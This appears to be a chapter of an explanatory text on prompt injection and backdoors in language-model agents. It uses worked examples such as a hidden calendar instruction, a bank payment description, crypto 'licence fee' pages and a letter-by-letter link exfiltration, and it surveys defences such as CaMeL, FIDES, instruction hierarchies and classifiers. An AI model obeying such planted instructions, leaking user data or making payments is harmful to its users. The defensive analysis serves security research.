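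Retraining can even set off a backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which fine-tuning the model is the trigger. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that a supplier can rebuild any neural network so that it gives the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the usual training method. A builder who tried to teach such a model something new would notice quickly, because the training would have no effect.

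TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoors, shifted its focus over the years from detecting them to limiting their effects. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) recommends using several defences together and describes the problem as unsolved. Theorists have also looked for ways to remove backdoors without detecting them first, as in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024).

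### Signatures, build records and inventories

Builders can also ask where a component came from. The records that answer this question prove different things.

| Record | What a valid one proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature on a model or package | Someone with the signing key signed these exact bytes, and nobody has changed them since | Whether someone stole the key, and whether the model behaves well |
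| Build record | The named build system made this file from the named source | Whether malicious code ran during the build |
| Signed inventory of components | The publisher declared this list of parts and versions | Whether the list is complete, and whether the parts are safe |

An attack in May 2026 shows how a malicious package can have a valid build record. The attackers compromised 42 packages from TanStack, a set of tools for building web applications, and the attack spread to packages from other organisations. The same campaign hit the AI companies Mistral AI and Guardrails AI. The attackers got their own code to run inside TanStack's automated build system, where it obtained temporary permission to publish. TanStack said that nobody had stolen its publishing tokens. Because TanStack's own build system had produced the malicious packages, they carried valid build records at Level 3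 of SLSA, a public standard for such records. The security company StepSecurity called this the first documented case of its kind for a worm on npm, the main index of JavaScript packages.

An inventory helps most after someone has discovered an attack. A company with a good inventory could have identified within minutes which of its products contained the malicious versions of LiteLLM. It would also have needed a history of past installations, because a build machine might have fetched a malicious version, used it once and deleted it. The security firm CloudSEK warns that stolen credentials can keep working for weeks or months after the package is removed.

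A signature on a model protects the builder from a repository or network operator who swaps the file, but not from the signer. Snoogle could sign its loan classifier, publish an accurate build record and list every component, and the bank would still have a backdoored classifier. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss a stronger kind of evidence, a cryptographic proof that the supplier ran an agreed training procedure on agreed data. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers used in training, or otherwise ensure that Snoogle had not chosen them. Producing such a proof takes considerably more computation than the training. The bank must also specify the training procedure, and it may not know enough to do so if it hired the supplier for its expertise.

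## Instructions hidden in what a language model reads

A language model can follow an attacker's instructions even if it has no backdoor and was loaded from a safe file by non-malicious code. The attacker only has to get text into the model's input.

### One sequence of tokens

The program that runs a language model joins the developer's instructions *d*, the user's request *u* and whatever the assistant has looked up, *r*, end to end, and the model computes

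P(next token) = f_θ(*d* + *u* + *r*).

The model processes every token with the same parameters θ, and each new token can depend on all the earlier ones. Developers put markers between the parts, such as one that opens the user's turn, but these markers are also tokens, and they have an effect because the training examples contained similar ones. Nothing in the network stops a sentence in *r* from having the effect it would have had in *d*.

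In an indirect prompt injection, a third party attacks a user by putting instructions in something the user's assistant will read. Google (2025) mentions emails, documents and calendar invites as possible carriers. This differs from a direct attack, in which the user words a request to get around the developer's restrictions.

Suppose a garden centre sends out a newsletter about tulips. The last line, in white type on a white background, is a request for any assistant reading the message to add the centre's spring sale to the recipient's calendar.

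1. The newsletter arrives. The spam filter lets it through, since it is an ordinary newsletter from a real shop.
2. The user asks an assistant to summarise the morning's mail, and the model outputs a request to the mail tool.
3. The mail tool returns the text of the message without its colours, so the white line looks like all the others.
4. The program adds this text to the sequence and runs the model again. The sequence now contains two requests, the user's for a summary and the garden centre's for a calendar entry.
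5. The model outputs a request to the calendar tool, with the date of the sale.
6. The calendar program checks that the assistant may add entries. It may, so the program adds the sale.
7. The user reads an accurate summary of the newsletter and notices the entry weeks later.

As with Hardy's compiler, every permission check passed. The harm here is one unwanted calendar entry, but an attacker could have used another line to request a different tool. Gibney's *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes a laboratory test of the first half of this attack, using a hidden instruction in an email and a single summariser. The summariser had no defences, so the test demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence about commercial products.

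Vissers and Van hamme (2026), in *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, sent €0.02 to a customer account at Bunq, a digital bank, and put an instruction in the payment's description. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant fetched the description with the other records and could then show a personalised phishing message inside the bank's own app, so an attacker would not need the customer's email address. Parameterised queries would not have prevented this, because they ensure that the database stores and returns the description exactly as the sender wrote it, including the instruction. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, which sells protection for AI agents and helped the bank secure the assistant.

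### Poisoned search collections

Many assistants answer questions by searching a collection of documents, such as a company's manuals, and adding the best matches to the model's input. A program first converts every passage into a list of numbers called an embedding, arranged so that passages on similar subjects get similar lists. It converts the question *q* in the same way and computes a similarity score for each passage *p*,

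sim(*q*, *p*) = ⟨*q*, *p*⟩ / (|*q*| |*p*|),

where |*q*| is the length of the list *q* in the geometric sense. The model then receives the few passages with the highest scores.

An attacker who can add a passage to the collection must make it rank high enough for the program to retrieve it, and the passage must then change the answer. Getting it retrieved is often easy, because an attacker who can guess the question can copy it into the passage. The size of the collection hardly matters, since pages about other subjects don't push the planted passage down the ranking. In 2024 Zou and colleagues found that five planted texts per question were usually enough to control the answer, even in a database of millions of texts.

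A planted passage may contain no instruction. If it gives a false refund policy, a model that correctly treats everything it retrieves as information will repeat the false policy to customers. Teaching the model to tell instructions from data doesn't prevent this, but restricting who can edit the collection and recording who wrote each passage both help.

### The comparison with SQL injection

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in December 2025, NCSC technical director David C argues that security engineers who treat prompt injection and SQL injection as the same will choose the wrong defences. He accepts that the two attacks look alike. Suppose a recruiter's system asks a model to score a CV, and the candidate has hidden a line in it telling the model to approve the application. Data then acts as an instruction,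 just as it does when a visitor types SQL into a web form.

A parameterised query prevents SQL injection because a database engine handles instructions and data differently. A language model only predicts the next token from the text so far, so the developer has no equivalent placeholder for untrusted data. David C concludes that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way SQL injection is. He calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies, and says that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for one.

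The right separation is also harder to define. In the bank's query, the visitor's text only needs to match a name. But a user may tell an assistant to deal with Dana's message, and if Dana has asked to move lunch to one o'clock, the assistant should move it. Whether a sentence in *r* may cause an action depends on what the user asked for in *u*, which is written in English. Forbidding retrieved text from ever influencing an action would be safe, but like plain noninterference it would rule out much of what people want.

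Developers can partly address this problem by training models to treat instructions and data differently. David C's description fits a model fresh from pretraining better than one with this further training. In 2024, Chen and colleagues at Berkeley proposed "structured queries", modelled on the database remedy. They reserve certain tokens as boundary markers, and an ordinary program deletes anything resembling those markers from untrusted text. They then train the model on examples where the data section contains an instruction and the correct output ignores it.

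The first step guarantees that no outsider can forge a boundary, whatever string they send, so the model receives a reliable record of which text came from whom. It doesn't guarantee how the model will use that record. A database processes the separated text with a parser whose rules are known, but a language model processes it with a trained network, and the only evidence that the network respects the boundary comes from tests.

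The NCSC's central point still holds, although it describes how today's models work and doesn't prove that a better design is impossible. David C says only that there is "a good chance" that no complete remedy will appear. The trainers can claim only that injection has become much rarer in tests. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that injection isn't the kind of problem one solves and moves on from.

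### What researchers have found on the web

Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and Pellegrino (2026) report the largest published count of injections in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses from an October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases typical of injections, then checked the matches by grouping and manual review. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. They found more through two search engines for internet-connected machines, which brought the total to 15,387.

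Very few of these injections were attempts at theft. Site owners had written about 80% of the injections in the crawl, and visitors' comments accounted for under 2%. The most common template was an order for the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers, which would frustrate a company scraping the site for data. The table covers the whole collection, and one injection can count under several purposes.

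| Apparent purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the system that reads the page | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 |
| Detecting AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Promoting a product, site or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets or a system's instructions | 13 |

Fifty-four templates covered 95% of the injections. This may partly reflect the method, since a search for known phrases finds people who copy them. The count would miss an attacker who wrote a polite, original sentence for one company's assistant, as well as anything sent by email.

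In April 2026 Google reported a similar search of several monthly crawls. Its team matched known phrases, had Gemini judge whether each one was out of place on its page, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, requests to add context to summaries, attempts to promote businesses, and a page designed to send endless text to any AI that visited. A few injections were meant to obtain data or delete files, but they were crude, and several looked like experiments. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google gave no totals, so the increase could have been from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The crawls also leave out most social media.

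The security company Forcepoint published ten live cases the same week. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani reports one page with complete instructions for a $5,000 PayPal payment and another with a command to delete a backup folder. Other cases look more like jokes, such as a request for a poem about corn and an instruction to repeat the word "cows". Sewani calls the attacks "actively weaponized" but documents no agent that obeyed one. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns, though Forcepoint thought the templates shared between sites suggested organised tooling. Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, has also reported live cases, including its first sighting of a page written to get past an AI system that reviews ads.

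SC Media's *Malicious websites trick AI agents into crypto payments, context poisoning* describes a site found by Zscaler, another security company. The site offered a fake Python library and climbed the search rankings by packing its pages with programmers' search terms. It used off-screen text to instruct AI agents to pay a small "licence fee" in cryptocurrency. Zscaler linked the site's author to ten code repositories tied to similar sites, which suggests a campaign. When Zscaler gave 26 models a browser and a test wallet, four paid, including Google's Gemini 3 Flash. The attacker's wallet had received some money, but no payment matched the fee, so there is no confirmed victim.

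Injections have also been found in the connectors and add-ons that builders install. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that Ox Security, which sells software-security products, examined 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026 and flagged some as suspicious. Among the suspicious connectors that use MCP, a common standard for linking models to tools, 22% contained prompt injection or a poisoned tool description, and 16% ran code on installation or import. Among the suspicious "skills", which are packaged instructions for agents, 26% contained prompt injection or a poisoned description, and none ran code on installation or import.

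Confirmed losses are rare. Bankr, which runs a trading bot that takes orders in plain language, acknowledged in May 2026 that it had lost money from 14 wallets and promised to repay it all. The Merkle's *Bankr Exploit Exposes AI Trading Risks As Platform Confirms Wallet Breach* puts the loss at $170,000 or more. According to the initial analysis, the attacker got Grok, xAI's chatbot, to turn a disguised message into a plain command, and Bankr's bot treated the command as authorised because it came from Grok. Attack of the Fanboy's *X user asked Grok to translate a Morse code message* had reported a similar transfer of about $200,000 two weeks earlier. In both accounts the attacker posted the message openly and no user's assistant came across it by chance, so these cases fall between direct and indirect injection.

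### Training a model to rank its instructions

One defence trains the model to prioritise some sources over others. In 2024 Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI described an "instruction hierarchy", with the developer's instructions at the top, then the user's, then text from tools and web pages. They built training examples in which lower-ranked text conflicts with higher-ranked text. The target output is what the model would have produced without seeing the conflicting lower-ranked instruction. In the garden centre example, the model should summarise the newsletter without creating a calendar entry.

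This is ordinary training on a sample of attacks. It lowers the success rate of new attacks because they often resemble old ones, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on the success rate of those that don't.

The variety of attacks used to train a model may matter more than their number. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment with two automated attack tools and one small model, Qwen3-4B. The first tool found 7,132 working attacks and the second found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each set, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both copies. The most effective one succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against the copy trained on the larger set and on 11 of 40 against the other. The gap could be due to chance in a test this small, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four setups.

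According to the paper that introduced PIPETTE, an attack tool that finds a working trick keeps rewording it, so training on thousands of attacks may teach a model to resist only a few tricks. PIPETTE rewards the attack tool for finding new techniques. It also trains the model to check, before each action, whether it serves the user's request. Standard attacks then succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average, and the model finished about as many ordinary tasks as before. Attackers who could rewrite their text over about 250 tries still succeeded on up to 10% of the 40 hardest tasks.

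### Marking data and encoding it separately

A developer can also change the input without changing the model's parameters. Microsoft's researchers tried three ways of marking untrusted text, which they called spotlighting. They put delimiters around the text, inserted a special symbol between all its words, or converted it into another encoding that the model can still read. The developer explains the marking in the instructions and tells the model not to follow any instructions in the marked text. David C lists this among the measures that make injection harder.

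Delimiters around untrusted text have the same weakness as quotation marks in SQL, because an attacker who knows them can write the closing one. Using a random delimiter for each request prevents this. Putting a symbol between all the words gives more protection, because it marks the text as untrusted throughout and not just at the start of a long document. Encoding the text stops it from looking like an instruction, but only a capable model can read encoded text accurately, and it may still follow an instruction it has decoded.

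Khodayari's team found indirect evidence that cues in a page's structure help models resist injected instructions. They ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarised pages containing real injections. When the models received only a page's plain text, up to 8% of the injections worked on the smaller models. When the input kept structure such as headings and hidden elements, the rate fell to between 0.2% and 1.1%. Many of the injections were crude, so the comparison between formats is more useful than the rates themselves.

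Other researchers have changed how the network represents the text. A model converts each token into a list of numbers, *e*, before doing anything else. For tokens from untrusted sources, the program can add a fixed list *s* or apply a fixed rotation *Q*:

*e*′ = *e* + *s*, or *e*′ = *Qe*.

An attacker chooses the words, and therefore *e*, but cannot control whether the program applies the change, so every token carries a label that the attacker cannot remove. This is about as close as anyone has come to putting the question mark inside the model. However, the later layers are still trained on examples, and nothing guarantees that they will use the label on every input. Developers also have to train the model to work with the new representation, so a builder who only rents access to a model cannot add these labels.

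### Classifiers that screen content

A classifier is a second model that reads a document before the assistant does and estimates whether it contains an injection. It reduces the number of attacks that reach the assistant without changing the assistant itself. Since the classifier is also a trained network, an attacker can look for wording that it misses. David C is particularly wary of filters that block known phrases, because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack.

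When attacks are rare, even an accurate classifier can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a classifier catches 99% of injections and wrongly flags one harmless page in a thousand. If one page in 124,000 contains an injection, as in Khodayari's crawl, the classifier will flag about 124 harmless pages for each real case. Many of the false alarms will be articles about prompt injection, which quote the same phrases. Google found that most of its initial matches were of this kind.

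A detector's usefulness also depends on what happens to the documents it flags. PromptGuard, a detector in the Qwen3-4B experiments, discards them. Under one attack, it blocked slightly more injections than PIPETTE did, but the agent finished only 16% of users' tasks because it had lost the documents it needed. An attacker could also add an obvious injection to a message just to get the message discarded, which would be an availability attack like the dictionary attack on the spam filter.

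How much protection a classifier adds depends on its quality. In browser tests of Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic found that 8.0% of all the attacks the model encountered succeeded against the model alone, 7.6% with older safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. The attacker had 100 attempts in each environment.

### The rates that laboratories report

A system card is the document a developer publishes with a new model to report its tests. Anthropic's cards give injection success rates for stated numbers of attempts, which show how much repeated attempts help an attacker. The Opus 4.6 rows below come from VentureBeat's account of the February 2026 card. The other rows come from the July card for Opus 5, as quoted in Schneier (2026), *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*. Gray Swan, a security company, runs a benchmark of indirect injections.

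| Model | Test | Attempts | Attacks succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding, no added safeguards | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use, no added safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use, no added safeguards | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical computer use, with safeguards | 200 | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.5% |
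| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1 | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | 2.0% |
| Muse Spark (Meta) | Gray Swan | 15 | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Gray Swan | 15 | 20.0% |

The figures for Meta's and OpenAI's models are in Anthropic's card too, and Anthropic has an interest in the comparison.

A model's resistance to prompt injection can vary widely between settings. Opus 4.6 resisted 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attacks usually succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. An overall failure rate therefore depends on the mix of tasks in the test. For browser use, Opus 5 had no failures in 129 scenarios, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. That result is compatible with a true failure rate of about 2%, even if future attacks come from the same distribution as the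 tests.

Later models have kept most of the gain. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test it includes, but warns that it is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions. Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, nearly matched the larger ones against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), it did worse than Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly in graphical computer use. Most of the Haiku tests left out the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products.

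Attack success rates vary widely among models from different developers. Gray Swan's tracker puts the rate at 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for a model from Nvidia, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The article doesn't give the number of attempts, so its figures can't be compared with those in the table.

Repeated attempts help an attacker less than they would if each attempt were independent. A very strong attack worked on Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts, 33.6% of the time within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If the attempts were independent, the last figure would be 99%, so the successes must be concentrated in certain situations, as they were with the backdoored agents, and an attacker who can choose the situation will pick one of those.

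A victim may also see fewer attempts than a test involves. David C advises developers to log failed tool requests, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. But an attacker who can open an account with the same assistant can refine the attack on their own mailbox, then send the victim only the message that worked.

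## System designs that limit what untrusted content can cause

An attacker who can test messages on an assistant in their own mailbox may well find one that gets past the victim's assistant. Some designers therefore assume that the model will follow any instruction it reads, and they build the surrounding software so that this can't lead to a forbidden action. Because an ordinary program checks each action, their threat model can include attackers who can write any text at all.

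Parameterised queries give the same kind of guarantee for databases, but an assistant has to handle a much wider range of tasks than a query does. In June 2025, eleven researchers from IBM, Google, Microsoft, ETH Zurich and elsewhere catalogued secure designs for agents. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes them as acknowledging that these designs explicitly prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Builders therefore have to weigh the usefulness a design gives up against the attacks it stops.

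### Three abilities that should not meet

The simplest rule requires no new software. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection", warned against combining three things in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside world. An agent with all three can read a malicious message, collect the user's secrets and send them to the attacker. If any one is missing, this theft is impossible, however thoroughly the message misleads the model. Willison considers outside communication the easiest to remove, but builders often overlook a channel. For example, an agent that can only load images can leak a password by putting it in an image's web address, which the site's operator can read in the server's log.

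Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this idea. It allows an agent no more than two of the following properties in one session, unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input;
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data;
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

The Rule of Two's main addition to the trifecta is "change state". The trifecta doesn't cover the unwanted calendar entry caused by the garden centre's newsletter, because nothing was stolen. Under the Rule of Two, the assistant had all three properties and would have needed approval before adding the sale to the calendar.

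Meta gives three ways to make an email assistant comply. The assistant can read mail only from trusted senders (no A), run in a test environment with nothing worth stealing (no B), or send mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft (no C). Each has drawbacks, and the first fails if an attacker takes over a trusted sender's account. An agent can also change which properties it has during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then permanently disabling outside communication before it opens internal files.

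In a November post in *Prompt injection*, Willison (2025) praised the rule for covering more than theft but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of A and C "safe". An agent without private data can still do damage by acting on a stranger's instructions. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that B includes any system that matters, so an agent without B could act only in a harmless place such as an isolated sandbox. Meta then changed the label to "lower risk". On Ayzenberg's reading, the rule is sound but depends on someone correctly deciding which systems matter.

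### Asking the user

An assistant that reads mail from strangers and answers it from the user's account needs all three properties, so under Meta's rule its safety depends on human approval. A study that Anthropic published in August 2026, described in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, gives some evidence of how well people review an agent's requests. In the study, 1,053 paid developers worked with a coding agent that asked for permission before acting. Partway through each session, the testers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it.

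Anthropic used this result to argue for "auto mode", in which a model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place and which would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic was promoting its own feature, and paid testers may have been less careful than they would be with their own files. Approval may also work better when requests are rare and easy to understand, though the study didn't test this. Someone who sees dozens of cryptic commands an hour will tend to click "yes", but might stop at a single question about paying £4,800 to an unfamiliar account. Still, a policy that requires the user's approval for an action protects only against actions that a tired person would refuse.

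### CaMeL: planning before reading

In 2023 Willison proposed giving an assistant two models, one that plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, and another that reads untrusted text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind found a gap in this design, and in 2025 they closed it with a system called CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"). Willison explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025).

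1. The planning model receives the request and a list of tools, but no mail. It writes a short program in a restricted version of Python:

```
mail = find_mail(subject="invoice", date=today)
invoice = query_quarantined_llm(
    "Find the payee's account and the amount due", mail,
    output_schema=Invoice)
send_payment(to=invoice.account, amount=invoice.amount)
```

2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line and fetches the mail. It labels the result as coming from an outside sender.
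3. The reading model extracts the details. Its output has to fit a fixed form with one account number and one amount. The interpreter gives both values the mail's label, because both came from the mail.
4. Before the payment, the interpreter checks the policy for that tool. A sensible policy would allow payments to accounts on the user's list of approved payees and ask the user about any other account.
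5. If the check succeeds, the interpreter makes the payment.

In CaMeL, labels called capabilities record where a value came from and who may read it. The outcome depends on what the attacker puts in the email.

| Attacker's text | Outcome |
|---|---|
| An order to forward the user's bank statements | Nothing happens, because the program has no step that forwards anything and the reading model has no tools |
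| The attacker's own account number | The interpreter stops and asks the user, because the account came from the mail and isn't on the list |
| An approved supplier's account, with £4,800 in place of £480 | The payment goes through |

The first outcome is the same however the mail is worded. Nothing in the mail can add a step, because the planning model writes the program before the interpreter fetches the mail. This is a form of noninterference, but it covers only the plan, not the values that pass through it. The second attack defeated the 2023 design. An attacker who misled the reading model could not call a tool, but could choose the account number that the program passed to one.

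The third attack could come from a dishonest supplier, or from someone who sends a false invoice in a supplier's name to cause trouble. The user told the assistant to take the amount from the mail, so the policy has to allow that. A cap of £1,000 would limit the loss, but any false amount below it would still pass.

Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, prove a limit that explains why better software doesn't solve this. Consider a system that decides from text alone, with nothing to show who wrote it. Let *p*_L be the probability that it permits an action when a legitimate source wrote the relevant record, and *p*_A the probability when an attacker did. Then

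*p*_L − *p*_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A).

P_L and P_A are the distributions of the text in the two cases. TV is the total variation distance between them, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.1 and the system accepts 95% of genuine invoices, it must accept at least 85% of forged ones. If the distance is 0, it accepts both equally often. CaMeL's labels don't help, because genuine and forged invoices both arrive by mail and get the same label. The bank would need to authenticate the supplier, for example with a digital signature, and even then a dishonest supplier could sign a false amount.

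CaMeL's developers acknowledge that users have to write and maintain its policies, and that frequent requests for approval wear people down. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he still struggles to think through such policies. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python, because features such as exceptions and dynamic typing make it hard to work out in advance where a program could send data. An exception is an error that makes a program jump to another step, so untrusted data that causes an error can affect which steps run.

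### FIDES: labels on everything the planner has read

CaMeL's program can branch on an answer from the reading model, but the planning model has to foresee each branch. If a user asks an assistant to complete the tasks due today in a to-do app, nobody can list the steps without reading the tasks. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) define this difficulty precisely in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*. Let T(*d*) be the set of action sequences that would complete a task when the agent's mail, files and other stores contain data *d*. The task is data-independent if a single sequence belongs to T(*d*) for every possible *d*. Otherwise it is data-dependent, and the planner has to learn something about the data to succeed.

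FIDES, a system from Microsoft, lets the planner work one step at a time and read trusted results as it goes. Each piece of data has two labels, one for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and one for confidentiality (who may read it). Combined data takes on the restrictions of all its sources. If one document is for Ana and Ben and another is for Ben and Carla, only Ben may read a summary of both. FIDES labels the planner's whole conversation in the same way. Once the planner reads a stranger's mail, the conversation becomes untrusted, much as Biba's low-water mark policy lowers a program's integrity level after it reads less trusted data. A policy engine then refuses consequential actions.

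When a result would change the conversation's label, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name, which keeps the planner useful. A model without tools can then answer a question about the hidden text in a fixed format. A policy might let the planner see a yes-or-no answer, because it can't contain an instruction. An attacker who wrote the hidden text may still control which answer the planner gets. FIDES would handle the invoice much as CaMeL does, and the false amount would pass here too if the policy accepted amounts from mail.

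Costa and colleagues assume that the attacker can change data from untrusted sources and observe the effects of some tool calls. They treat the user, the models and the tool descriptions as trusted, so their guarantee doesn't cover a malicious connector whose publisher hides an instruction in its description. Their confidentiality property, explicit secrecy, is weaker than noninterference because it covers secrets that the system passes along as data, but not those that someone could infer from which action the agent chose.

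Both teams tested their systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks, such as handling email and bank payments, with injections planted in the data that tools return. In a June 2025 revision of their paper, Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system. FIDES, with suitable policies, stopped every attack in the benchmark. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the planner, it completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic agent under policy enforcement, and 16% more with the o1 reasoning model.

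CaMeL's figures measure how much performance an agent loses when protection is added. The FIDES figures measure how much performance hiding data recovers when policies are enforced, since a basic agent reads everything and soon loses permission to act. With the policy checks switched off, FIDES did 6.3% worse than the basic agent because of its extra complexity. It was also vulnerable to injection, so the protection comes from the checks, and the hidden variables only reduce the performance lost to them.

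### OpenAI's comparison with social engineering

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) starts from attacks that look like ordinary business messages. It reproduces one that outside researchers reported in 2025, an email about "restructuring materials". Among routine tasks, the email told the recipient's AI assistant that it had full authorisation to look up an employee's name and address and submit them to a "compliance validation system". In testing, the attack worked 50% of the time when the user asked for deep research on the day's mail about new employees. OpenAI argues that a filter is unlikely to catch such a message, because detecting it is as hard as detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

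OpenAI compares an agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the employer limits how much one worker can refund. To find where an agent needs such limits, OpenAI looks for sources, through which an attacker can influence the agent, and sinks, which are abilities that become dangerous in the wrong context. Following a link is a sink because the address can carry stolen data. In most cases OpenAI knows of, safety training makes the model refuse the attack. If the attack gets past this training, a mechanism called Safe Url is meant to detect that information from the conversation is about to go to a third party. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the request and has the agent try another way.

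In a separate post on link safety, OpenAI says this check is meant to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the web address itself, and that it doesn't guarantee that a page is trustworthy or free of harmful instructions.

OpenAI doubts that a general guarantee is possible. Fortune (2025) quotes the company as saying that prompt injection, like scams, "is unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder, which describes the comparison with scams as misleading, reports that OpenAI called deterministic guarantees "challenging". The comparison does break down in one respect, because a con artist has to fool each person separately, while a message that fools one copy of a model will probably fool many others. But it also suggests a good approach, which is to avoid relying on a model that can't be deceived, just as banks don't rely on having tellers who can't be.

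Willison, by contrast, argues that stopping 99% of attacks is a failing grade in application security, because attackers look for the remaining 1%. He welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that didn't simply add more AI. Both sides agree that software should limit what a misled agent can do, and OpenAI's sources and sinks are a coarse form of the information-flow control that CaMeL uses. But OpenAI relies more on the model. CaMeL keeps untrusted text away from the planner, while OpenAI lets the model read it, expects training to stop most attacks and adds controls at the most dangerous sinks.

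The better approach depends on the task. A bank can write a complete policy for payments, so it would be careless to rely on a model's judgement there. But nobody can write a complete policy for "deal with my inbox", so a guarantee would either cover only part of the task or forbid much of what the user wanted. OpenAI takes a position close to the CaMeL team's in its enterprise guidance, which says that authorisation and policy controls "must remain effective when agents are mistaken or misaligned".

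### Influence that leaves no copied text

A link check can fail to stop leaks even if the agent never writes an address. Claude's tool for fetching web pages would open only addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned or that appeared on a page it had already fetched, so the agent couldn't add a secret to an address it had written itself. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul got around these rules. On his page, Paul claimed that an AI assistant had to authenticate itself by finding its user's profile alphabetically, and he offered a link for each letter. The agent spelled out the user's name by following one link after another, and the server recorded its path. Each click reveals one of 26 letters, or about 4.7 bits (log₂ 26), so an eight-letter name takes eight clicks. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer. Anthropic fixed the flaw by preventing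 the tool from following links from fetched pages.

Conventional tracking tools follow values as a program copies them. Cai, Wen and Tang (2026) argue in *Ghost in the Agent* that this method fails when data passes through a language model, and give two examples. In one, a hidden line on a web page asks a research agent to include a confidential patient note in its memo, reworded in polished language. The memo reveals the diagnosis and treatment without repeating any sentence from the note. In the other, a poisoned search result states that all results must be sent to a certain address before any further processing, and the agent sends its own research there. The agent's request contains little or none of the attacker's text, but the agent would not have made it without reading that text.

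NeuroTaint checks the agent's logs afterwards for such influence. It builds a graph of where each item came from, then compares the meaning of a suspicious action's content with that of earlier sources. If it finds no match, it replaces the suspected source with neutral text and estimates whether the agent would still have taken the action. On 400 scenarios that its developers built from 20 agent frameworks, 92.1% of the flows it reported were real, and it found 93.5% of the real ones. Its combined score was 0.928, compared with 0.522 for FIDES.

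This comparison is less damaging to FIDES than it looks, because Cai's team tested FIDES as a detector of paths between known tools, and the second example got past that version. In the design Costa and colleagues describe, the label covers everything a planner does after reading a poisoned search result, so the planner can't take a consequential action, whether it copies the text, rewords it or merely obeys it. The stronger criticism from Cai's team is that labels are too blunt. A rule that treats every web page as dangerous also stops legitimate research, so a builder will be tempted to relax it. NeuroTaint is more discriminating, but it works only after the event, and an attacker could look for the 6.5% of flows it misses. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of the field by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists both NeuroTaint and FIDES as not yet peer-reviewed.

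An agent can also leak secrets through what it leaves unchanged. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to clean up a shared page of true and invented statements about a person. The statements it declined to delete were the true ones. Without using prompt injection, this attack and two others extracted between 43.8% and 75.6% of the protected items from an agent instructed to check for consent.

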